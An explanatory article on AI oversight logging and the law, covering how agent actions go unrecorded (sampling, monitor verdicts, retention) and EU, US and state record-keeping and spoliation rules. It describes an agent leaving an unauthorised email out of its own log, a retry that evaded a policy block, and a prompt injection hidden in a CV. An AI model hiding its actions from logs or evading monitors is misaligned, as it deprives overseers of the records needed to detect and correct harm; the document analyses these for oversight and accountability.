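# When May an AI Oversight System Decline to Record an Incident?

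## What does an AI oversight system record, and what counts as declining?

An AI oversight system combines software and people to monitor what AI agents do, and it may block, report or record their actions. Companies run such systems because agents now send email, change databases and run code with little human attention to each step. When one of these actions causes harm, people who deal with it afterwards, such as a security team, a regulator or a customer's lawyer, depend on what the system recorded, which is often less than it detected. The omission may come from a privacy rule, a cost-saving default, a crashed server or a model's own judgement. Whether it is lawful or defensible depends a good deal on the cause.

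### Agents, incidents and logs

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an AI agent, a language model running tools in a loop to reach a goal, and describes each step of the loop. When a message arrives, the runtime, which is the ordinary program wrapped around the model, assembles a prompt from the message, the agent's instructions, its memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text that may contain a request to use a tool, for example to send an email with a given recipient and attachment. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the list of messages, and passes the list back to the model for the next step. Because other software carries out the model's requests, someone could observe the action inside the runtime, at the tool, or at the company's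 mail server.

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer customer-service messages. At 10:02 the agent emails a file of 4,000 customer records to an address outside the company. The retailer's monitor, the part of the oversight system that judges actions, reviews the email only after it has been sent. (A monitor can be a fixed rule, a classifier or another language model.) At 10:05 the agent tries to send the file to the same address again, and the monitor blocks it. The agent may have misread a request, or it may have followed instructions that an outsider planted in a message; the example works either way.

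The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, offers a vocabulary for the two emails. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be

- injury to people's health,
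- disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights,
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the definition expressly takes in near misses.

Under these definitions, the sent email is very probably an incident. It exposes 4,000 people's data, which in many countries breaches a legal duty to protect it, and the OECD text also counts an organisation's financial and reputational losses as harm to property. The blocked email is a hazard. However, because the definition includes a "series of events", an investigator could treat both attempts as one incident, and an account that left out the blocked email would then be incomplete. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda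 and Rispal, 2025) uses the same definitions in a template of 29 reporting criteria, seven of which the template marks as mandatory. The template is a model for governments to adapt and does not itself bind companies.

An incident report of that kind is written after the event and draws on the log, the list of events that a system records automatically as they happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that an agent's log contain every input and output: the prompts, any outside material the model read, its reasoning traces, its actions, the results that tools returned, and timestamps and identifiers to tie these together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers for much the same, plus the plans that the agent rejected. Existing tools often record less. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang,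 Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Without a record of permissions, the retailer's log could show the email but not whether the agent had authority to send it.

### Five places where a record can fail to appear

The email passes through capture, screening, judgement, writing and retention between the agent's request and an entry that someone can read a month later. At any of these stages, a record may be missing because someone set a rule that excluded it, a model's decision left it out, something broke, or someone deleted the data.

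Capture is when software first registers the email. Most of the tools that Wang and colleagues reviewed run inside the agent's runtime or framework, close to the model's reasoning. A smaller group monitors from outside, at a tool or a network gateway, where it catches actions the internal logger missed but records less about why the agent took them. Much of what goes unrecorded is left out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in. For tool calls, it recommends recording the tool's name and makes the arguments optional. Under those defaults, the retailer's log would show a call to the email tool but omit the address and the attachment because of a deliberate rule, even if nobody at the retailer had ever thought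 about it.

When an agent writes its own log, the model can choose what to capture. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the agent's log lists three emails but an independent gateway recorded four. It also proves that if the agent leaves out an unauthorised email, its log is identical to the log of a world in which it never sent one, so any sound rule that uses only that log has to return "undecidable". Capture can also fail because of a malfunction, such as a probe crash. Deletion is possible at this stage too, if the runtime clears its list of messages before anything has copied it.

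Screening determines which captured events go any further. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* guide describes two common methods. Head sampling selects a fixed share of traces, say 5%, at the start, regardless of what happens later (a trace is the linked record of one run). At that rate, a run containing both emails has a 95% chance of being dropped. Tail sampling waits until most or all of the run is in and then applies criteria, such as keeping every trace that contains an error. This could be worse for the retailer, because the mail tool counts an email as a success even if it sends a file to the wrong person. If the two emails are in separate traces and a block registers as an error, the rule keeps the trace of the blocked email and drops the trace of the one that leaked the data.

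Both methods are deliberate rules, and the guide advises against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data. If a small model picked which runs the monitor should review, screening would become a model's choice. The guide also warns that an overloaded tail sampler can fall back on cruder methods, which is closer to a technical failure. It seems better to count tail sampling as screening than as deletion because, although the sampler must hold a trace before discarding it, no log entry ever existed.

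At the judgement stage, the monitor decides what it has seen. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor had gone through tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none reached the highest level. Such a monitor therefore raises no alert on almost everything it reads. If the system logs only flagged actions, the monitor's verdict also determines whether a record exists. The monitor might mistake the leaked customer file for a routine order confirmation, which would be an error. It might also recognise the leak and choose to leave it out, perhaps because its instructions tell it not to store personal data. The log would look the same in both cases, as it would if the monitor had timed out or someone had emptied its queue of pending reviews.

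An event can pass every earlier stage and still not reach storage. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows how many people can affect the writing stage. Claude Code exports activity data only if someone turns export on, and it leaves out prompt text and tool details unless someone enables each separately. Administrators can impose settings across a company, but a developer can still turn off log export unless the administrator has locked that setting too. Failed exports appear as errors in a debug log, which an administrator may not routinely read. The software sends log events every five seconds by default, so a crash or deletion within that interval could lose unsent entries. When a model drafts the entry, it can also leave things out of its summary.

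Engineers have good tools for protecting entries once they exist. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks them on a scale from no protection, through append-only storage and entries chained by cryptographic hashes, to digital signatures that a third party can check. In the paper's tests, vetting each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. These tools protect integrity, meaning that nobody changed the entries after they were written, but they don't ensure completeness, meaning that the system recorded every event. If the system never records an email, checking the hash chain won't reveal the omission.

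Retention is the last stage. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The longer period depends on detection, so an email that the monitor wrongly judged harmless would be deleted after 30 days along with the harmless ones. Expiry under a rule like this differs from accidental loss, such as a disk failure, and from a person or agent with deletion rights choosing to remove one awkward entry.

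### Which omissions count as declining

Declining to record means leaving out an event the system saw, or could have seen, because of a rule, a setting or a model's choice. This includes the sampling rule, the tool-argument logging that nobody switched on, and the agent's choice not to report its own email, whether or not anyone had this particular email in mind.

A technical failure, such as a full disk, does not count as declining, because nobody chose to omit the record. Somebody did choose, though, whether the agent may continue while the log is down (a fail-closed system stops the action, a fail-open one lets it run). Later deletion does not count either, because the record existed and people could have used it. Courts have a separate doctrine, spoliation, for the loss or destruction of evidence that someone had a duty to preserve. Zero retention is harder to classify, but if a contract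 provides in advance that nothing will survive the session, no investigator ever has an entry to read, so it makes more sense to class it with declining than with deletion. A monitor that fails to flag an incident by mistake has not declined to record it. But an operator's rule that unflagged actions leave no entry is an instance of declining, and because of that rule the monitor's mistake leaves the incident unrecorded.

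Someone reading the log afterwards can rarely tell these cases apart. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of coverage cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded, and they leave the problem open. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might solve it.

### Blocking, content and who decides

Blocking an action and recording the attempt are separate jobs, and a system can do either without the other. Nian and colleagues describe an office agent whose record shows a query of customer data followed by an email. The record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent had then changed the content and retried, and that a human had approved the new version. The block prevented a harm at the time, but without a record of those steps an auditor cannot learn from it or tell a clean run from a retry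 that evaded the policy.

Recording that an event happened also differs from recording its content. In the same paper's terms, an action is "covered" if it appears in the record and "recoverable" if enough fields survive to reconstruct it. This distinction matters for the minimal entry, which states that an event happened, when, and why the system withheld its content. The entry's usefulness depends on the few fields it keeps. Nian and colleagues prove that if the record lacks even one field that a policy depends on, nobody can determine from it whether the agent complied, however many other events the log holds. To check a rule against mailing customer data to outsiders, an auditor needs to know the type of data and that the recipient was external, but not the customers' names.

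For the retailer, the possibilities look like this:

| | Full entry | Minimal entry | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email, 10:02 | Time; agent and version; the message that prompted the action; email tool, full address, attached file of 4,000 records; monitor's verdict and reasons; outcome: sent | 10:02, customer-service agent, email with customer data to an outside address, sent. Content withheld: personal data | Nothing in the log. The mail server and the recipient may still hold copies |
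| Blocked email, 10:05 | The same fields, with the rule that triggered the block; outcome: blocked | 10:05, customer-service agent, email with customer data to an outside address, blocked. Content withheld: personal data | Nothing in the log, and probably nothing anywhere else, since the message never left |

A full entry that includes the attachment also has a drawback, because it puts another copy of the 4,000 records in the log. OpenTelemetry describes a compromise, storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and putting only a reference to it in the log.

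It also matters who decided. The designer of the oversight software may have shipped it with logging of tool arguments switched off, the retailer that operates it may never have switched that logging on, or the monitor may have judged the email too sensitive to record. Any of these can leave the same blank in the record, but the three had different information at the time, and only the monitor could see this email.

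People have practical reasons to leave some of this out. Logs accumulate personal data that customers never agreed to have copied, and storage costs money. An entry that describes a leak can later be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Some content, such as working instructions for a weapon, is dangerous in the hands of anyone who can open the log. Those who object to omissions argue that without a record, nobody can find the cause of an incident or hold anyone responsible for it, and that the party choosing what to omit often has the most to lose from the entry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) asks for records that are "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy". Most people on either side could probably accept that standard, because it doesn't specify how much is enough.

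## Which laws require the record to be made?

In some settings, a legislature or regulator has already decided how much recording is enough. A duty to create is a legal duty to make a record in the first place, and it comes first because it applies whether or not anyone sues. A company that leaves out an entry required by statute breaks the law that day, however a court later treats the omission. The duty to preserve protects evidence that already exists, and it usually arises only once someone can reasonably expect a dispute. A retailer that never logged the 10:02 email may have nothing to preserve, so the first question is whether any law required it to log the email.

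Whether a law requires a record depends mostly on what triggers the duty. Under the EU's AI Act, one duty applies to a type of system, whether or not anything goes wrong, and a second applies to serious incidents. Under US securities law, a duty covers every business message a broker sends.

### The EU AI Act's logging duty

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its logging rules only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and toys, whose AI safety components can also count as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and markets it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that organisations have to work out for themselves whether a workflow is high-risk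 and which role they play. The retailer's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk, though the same software would be if the retailer used it to rank job applicants.

Under the first paragraph of Article 12, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The second paragraph ties the relevant events to three purposes:

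- spotting situations in which the system may come to present a risk (to health, safety or fundamental rights) or may undergo a substantial modification,
- post-market monitoring, which is the provider's collection of performance data after sale,
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in use.

If the retailer's agent were high-risk, both emails would fit the first purpose, so Article 12 reaches near misses as well as incidents.

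*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that Article 12 sets a minimum content for the log for only one use in Annex III, remote biometric identification. That log must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the inputs that matched and the people who checked the result. Mahale also checked whether technical standards fill the gap for the other uses. The Commission's instruction to the standards bodies on logging is 32 words long and refers them back to Article 12. A draft standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers how to identify the events worth logging, so the final version may supply some of the missing content.

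Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers each to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This limit matters for agents because the runtime, the model and the tools often belong to different companies, and Mahale observes that no single company need hold the whole trace. If the model's vendor deletes inputs and outputs after 30 days and the deployer never had a copy, it is hard to say that the deployer has failed to keep anything.

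None of these duties has started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, mainly because the standards and national authorities were late. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market before the rules apply, and further copies of the same type and model, unless their design later changes significantly. An agent launched in November 2027 and never redesigned might never have to keep a log, although replacing its underlying model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Once the duties apply, Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

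### Does every harmful act need an entry?

The wording of Article 12 favours a narrow reading, under which the system must be able to record but doesn't have to do so. The system must "allow for" recording, and its logging capabilities must "enable" it. Articles 19 and 26(6) then cover logs that the system has automatically generated, which excludes logs that were never created. On this reading, a provider complies by shipping an agent that can log its tool calls, even if logging is off by default. Legislators can write stricter rules when they want to, as in aviation, where cockpit voice recorders must run for the whole flight.

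There are two problems with stopping there. First, the stated aim of Article 12 is traceability, which a logging feature doesn't provide if nobody turns it on. Second, Article 26 separately requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to monitor the system's operation. If the instructions tell deployers to leave logging on, a deployer that turns it off breaches Article 26 regardless of how one reads Article 12.

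Spain's AI supervisory agency, in a non-binding guide to the logging rules, advises organisations to go through their risk-control measures one at a time, decide for each whether a given event needs a record, and write that decision into the risk documentation (AESIA, 2025). Under this approach an organisation can decline to record an event, but it has to decide in advance and in writing. A monitor's own choice at 10:02 to leave out the email would not follow the guide, and neither would a default setting that nobody at the retailer had considered.

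The guide's examples also log more than its method requires. For an insulin-delivery system, AESIA suggests logging the time and amount of every dose, with the patient's glucose level before and after. A harmful dose would then be logged even if nobody recognised the harm at the time. For agents, logging every action may be the safest way to comply, since the existence of an entry would not depend on the monitor's judgement.

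*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads more into the Article. It argues that logs of isolated outputs don't conform to it when people and AI systems share a task, because many failures come from confused delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes recording, among other things, each transfer of authority and who owned the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) more cautiously accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty. It places the problem under Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. A log could meet Article 12 and still have too little detail to show that anyone could have stepped in.

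The more cautious view seems closer to the text of Article 12, which probably doesn't require an entry for each harmful act. The article requires a system that can record the relevant kinds of event, and a harmful act is the clearest example of one. A provider whose design left out a whole class of such acts, say every outgoing email with an attachment, would struggle to defend that design. One missing entry caused by a monitor's mistake looks more like evidence of a weak design than a breach in itself. No court has decided the point, because the duty hasn't taken effect yet.

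### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the product regulator) in the country where the incident happened. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

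*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet have all the information may file an incomplete report first.

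Near misses and some serious security failures fall outside Article 73. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) stress that a compromise triggers the duty to report only if it leads to harm. If an attacker took control of a high-risk agent, the provider would owe no report under Article 73 until the agent caused one of the listed kinds of harm.

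After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wanted to reproduce the leak by rewriting the agent's instructions or clearing its memory would have to wait for that notice. Mahale fairly calls this an evidence-preservation clause, but it is narrow. It covers changes to the AI system, and the routine expiry of a log is not obviously such a change. The Omnibus goes further by letting the EU's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to retain whatever data and documents the Office considers necessary. These are chiefly systems built by the same company as their general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems in that group also report their incidents to the AI Office.

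The start date of Article 73 is not entirely settled. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Mahale gives that date, as do Pustozerova and colleagues. Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, gives the same date for the systems in Section A of Annex I.

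But it is unclear whom the Article binds before December 2027. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The exemption for systems already on the market is from "this Regulation", which, read literally, includes Article 73. If so, a company selling an unchanged recruitment system today has no duty to report incidents under it. The objection to this reading is that it would give almost no effect to the August 2026 date, which the legislature chose not to move. Official guidance hasn't resolved the matter. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, before the Omnibus, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft after the change. A provider would be unwise to rely on the literal reading to leave a death unreported. If Article 73 does bind providers now, their duty to investigate incidents starts about sixteen months before the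 Act requires the logs they would need, a mismatch that Mahale also criticises.

### Developers of the most advanced models

A separate group of laws applies to the companies that train the largest models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to keep track of, document and report serious incidents. The Omnibus did not change these duties. According to the law firm Cooley, they have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which covers incidents in detail in Commitment 9. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act have similar aims.

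| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Underlying duty: 2 August 2025; fines: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| First report due | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
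| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The Code has the most extensive provisions on records. Signatories undertake to report the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and related patterns from their monitoring, which can include data on near misses. They also undertake to keep the information they gather for at least five years from the date of the documentation or the incident, whichever is later. Pustozerova and colleagues describe Commitment 9 as the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. They note that it recognises developers can't reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards.

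SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its civil penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It sets a high threshold for a "critical safety incident". Death or injury counts if it results from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning roughly a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. No injury is required if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that hid its actions from the log could therefore create a reportable incident by doing so, if the case were grave enough.

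SB 53 also contains a rule that resembles a minimal entry, though it covers published documents, not logs. A developer may redact the safety documents it must publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or security. It must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The legislature thus accepted that a developer may withhold content from readers if it tells them something is missing and keeps the original.

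New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's model but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Neither state's law requires a log of each action an agent takes. Both require developers to report serious incidents, which they can do only if they discover them.

### Brokers and federal agencies

Two older US regimes impose a duty to record, one narrow and heavily enforced, the other broad and barely enforced.

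The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its Rule 17a-3 lists records these firms must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long they must keep them. Under Rule 17a-4(b)(4), a firm must keep the communications it receives and copies of those it sends, including internal ones, if they relate to its business. It must keep them for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule applies whether or not a message is important or harmful, so nobody has to judge an email before archiving it.

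In practice, this means firms must keep business off any channel they can't archive. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that employees, including supervisors, had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on personal devices, and that the firm had kept none of those messages. It paid the SEC $125 million. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms for similar failures. The SEC didn't need to prove that the lost messages concealed fraud.

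The rule should readily apply to a broker's AI agent. It covers communications "sent by" the firm, and an email that the firm's agent sends to a customer from the firm's account is the firm's message, whoever or whatever composed it. It is less clear whether the rule covers the agent's blocked drafts and internal reasoning. A blocked draft isn't a sent communication, and it is debatable whether messages between two pieces of software count as internal communications.

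The Federal Records Act imposes a much broader duty on US government agencies. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3101, the head of each agency must make and preserve records that adequately document its decisions, procedures and essential transactions, to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of the people its activities directly affect. The regulations expressly include substantive decisions that officials reach orally or electronically. If an agency let an AI agent refuse benefit claims, it would be hard to argue that the refusals needed no documentation, since they would affect applicants' rights just as an official's refusals would.

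That Act's weakness is enforcement. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that it gives private parties no right to sue for the recovery of records, which leaves recovery mainly to the agencies, the Archivist and the Attorney General. The requirement of "adequate" documentation also gives officials considerable discretion. Article 12 is closer to this standard than to the SEC's rule because it also defines the record by its purpose and lets the organisation determine which events matter, but unlike the Act, it is backed by fines.

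### Self-incrimination is no excuse

In the United States, a company usually cannot avoid a law requiring it to log its own failures by arguing that the law forces it to testify against itself. When individuals make this argument, it usually fails too, mainly because of the required-records doctrine.

During the Second World War, federal price controls required traders to keep records of their sales. Investigators subpoenaed the records of William Shapiro, a New York fruit and vegetable wholesaler, who produced them but claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. Prosecutors then charged him with forcing customers to buy unwanted goods along with the ones they had ordered. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that records kept under a valid regulatory requirement have public aspects and that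 the privilege doesn't cover them. A trader therefore can't refuse to keep a required record for fear that its contents will be incriminating.

In *Marchetti v. United States* and *Grosso v. United States* (both 1968), the Supreme Court let gamblers invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against federal tax rules that singled out people already suspected of crime. *Grosso* describes three features of records that fall outside the privilege: the government's purpose is essentially regulatory, the regulated person customarily keeps that kind of information, and the record has taken on public aspects. A logging rule for a lawful business such as AI development would probably meet all three conditions, but a rule that required only suspected fraudsters to log their agents' actions probably would not.

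Most AI companies are corporations, which have no Fifth Amendment privilege. An oversight system has none either, because it is not a person. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who holds a company's records can't refuse to produce them on the ground that they would incriminate the employee personally. The required-records doctrine therefore matters mainly to sole traders who run an agent in their own name.

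### The two emails under each law

One general law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to the retailer. Article 33(5) requires a company that controls personal data to document every personal data breach, even one too minor to report to the regulator. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedy. The duty applies whether a person or an agent sent the file. The table assumes that the retailer operates in the EU, and uses a different business as the example where a law covers only certain organisations.

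| Law | Sent email, 10:02 | Blocked email, 10:05 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(5) | The retailer must document the breach | Probably no duty, since no data left |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | No duty for a customer-service agent. If high-risk: the system must be able to log it, and any log must last at least six months | The same |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No duty for a customer-service agent. If high-risk: arguably reportable as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No report |
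| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No duty: the retailer doesn't develop frontier models, and the harm is far below the threshold | No duty |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, if the sender were a broker-dealer | Keep a copy for three years if the email relates to the firm's business | Probably no duty |
| Federal Records Act, if the sender were a US agency | Document it if it forms part of an essential transaction or affects people's rights | Depends on whether it shows a decision that needs documenting |

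The GDPR entry is separate from the log. Someone at the retailer writes it after discovering the breach, and may have no facts to write down if the oversight system left no trace of the 10:02 email. Outside high-risk systems, hardly any of these laws would require the retailer to record the blocked email, although it may be the best clue to why the agent sent the 10:02 email.

### When six months is too short

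An agent with long-term memory can cause harm long after the event that triggered it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built in small steps.

Suppose that in 2028, with the logging duties in force, the retailer uses its agent to rank job applicants and deletes each log entry after exactly six months. On 10 January an applicant submits a CV with a hidden instruction, and the agent saves a note to its memory that an outside address belongs to the company's archive. Nothing else happens until 5 June, when the agent starts copying a few applicants' files to that address each week. An employee notices on 1 September.

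By then the log goes back only to 1 March. Investigators can see every stolen file leave, but the entries for the CV and the saved note disappeared in July. They may find the note in the agent's memory but be unable to tell who put it there. If the retailer updated the agent's software in early June, investigators could easily blame the update. Nobody has declined to record anything, and the retailer may have believed throughout that it was following the law.

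Six months may not have been long enough. It is only the minimum, and the period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. That requirement is hard to reconcile with deleting the record of where an instruction came from while the agent still follows it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend documenting what an agent reads from and writes to its memory and where outside data came from, and they expect companies will often log more than the law requires. An easy improvement would be to start the six months for a memory entry only when the entry is no longer in the agent's memory. The retailer could then delete most of its log on schedule, as data-protection law may require, and still trace the note to the CV.

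Longer retention periods under other rules would help only if they covered the relevant records. The SEC's three-year period starts with each message, so a broker that received the planted instruction by email would still have it in September. The Code of Practice's five-year period covers information that a developer gathers about a serious incident. If the raw log expired before anyone knew about the incident, the developer would have nothing left from January to gather.

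## Is failing to record an incident the same as destroying evidence?

Suppose the customers whose records leaked at 10:02 sue the retailer in a US federal court, and the retailer has no log entry for the email. Their lawyers will want the judge to treat the missing entry as destroyed evidence, because courts have strong remedies for destroyed evidence and few for evidence that was never created. Spoliation means destroying, altering or failing to preserve evidence that one had a duty to preserve. A missing log entry usually falls outside this definition because there was no record to preserve. But an AI system holds much information in memory before it records anything, and at least one federal court has treated information held that way as already stored.

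### Why courts presume the worst

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a London goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith didn't produce them at the trial, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality and set the damages accordingly.

Lawyers now call this an adverse inference, meaning that a court allows or requires the conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party who lost it. The inference rests on the fact that people seldom destroy evidence that helps them. It works less well for carelessness, because if a technician wipes the wrong disk, the mistake is no evidence of what was on it.

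Some US courts nevertheless allowed the inference for negligence. They based this more on fairness than on logic, reasoning that if one side's fault has made a wrong verdict more likely, that side should bear the risk. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, lists the federal appeals courts for the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits in this group, plus the D.C. Circuit in at least one situation. The leading case was *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002). Most other circuits required bad faith.

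An amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure ended the negligence standard for electronic evidence on 1 December 2015. It did not change the law on physical objects, which leads to some odd results. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), the Fourth Circuit accepted that a court may dismiss a claim because a car was destroyed, even without bad faith, if the loss leaves the other side unable to defend itself. If someone carelessly deleted a log from the same car's computer, a federal court could not dismiss the claim or tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavorable to the party that lost it.

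### Rule 37(e), element by element

The rule covers electronically stored information that a party should have preserved because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable. A separate legal duty to keep records, such as the SEC's rule for brokers, doesn't automatically satisfy this requirement, but it can help a claimant. According to the 2015 article, a company that knew of a recording rule, normally followed it and ignored it once may have acted deliberately. If the recording rule exists to protect people like the claimant, a court may also find that the company should have foreseen the lawsuit.

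Information is **lost** only if further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) can't restore or replace it. It usually isn't lost if a copy exists elsewhere, as in a Sixth Circuit case in which someone had destroyed backups of emergency-call recordings but other copies remained. The mail server's copy of the 10:02 email would replace the address and the attachment, but not the monitor's verdict or the message that prompted the agent to send the file. The blocked email at 10:05 never reached the mail server, so there may be no replacement for any of it.

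The party must have failed to take **reasonable steps** to preserve the information. The test is objective and doesn't demand perfection. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a later article in the same journal, describes a case in which a company lost a computer's browsing history during a routine replacement, and the court found no failure. Courts expect more from parties with experience of litigation. They may also hold a party responsible for data that another company stores, if the party has a contractual right to obtain it. A retailer might therefore be held responsible if it could have requested its logs from the model's vendor but let them expire.

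**Prejudice.** If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", whatever the state of mind of the party that lost the information. In *Cahill v. Dart*, for example, the court barred one side from offering testimony about what people had seen on a missing stretch of videotape. Judges can also let the jury hear how the information disappeared. The rule leaves open which side has to prove prejudice. That can decide the outcome, because the customers can't show what a missing log entry would have contained.

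**Intent to deprive.** A court can impose the most severe measures only if it finds that the party that lost the information acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". It may then presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party. Allman (2024) describes the standard as "specific intent". Gross negligence doesn't meet it, and deliberate deletion may not either, because the standard depends on why the party deleted the information. In *Barnett v. Deere & Co.*, the court found no bad faith where the company had destroyed documents under a routine retention policy. In *Brown Jordan v. Carmicle*, the court inferred intent when a person with long IT experience deleted a lot of data and had no credible explanation.

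The two *Judicature* articles differ slightly on whether these severe measures also require prejudice. The earlier one reads the rule as not requiring it, while the later one treats proof of intent as creating an inference of prejudice that the other side can rebut.

### A record that never existed

Rule 37(e) applies only if there was something to preserve. Police body cameras have tested this point because an officer can avoid making a recording by not switching the camera on.

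In January 2017, sheriff's deputies in Maricopa County, Arizona, attended a minor traffic accident and let the driver go. About 20 minutes later she crossed the centre line and hit Gregory Zupancic's car head-on. Doctors later diagnosed her with diabetes. Zupancic sued the sheriff, Paul Penzone, arguing that the deputies should have done more to keep her off the road. The deputies' cameras had missed parts of both scenes. Some deputies hadn't recorded certain events, and one recording stopped abruptly at 1:26 p.m. while a colleague was writing the driver's citation.

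Zupancic asked for a spoliation instruction to the jury, but the trial judge refused, and the Arizona Court of Appeals agreed with the refusal. Howe (2021) wrote in *Zupancic v. Penzone* that spoliation means "the destruction of evidence, not the failure to create evidence".

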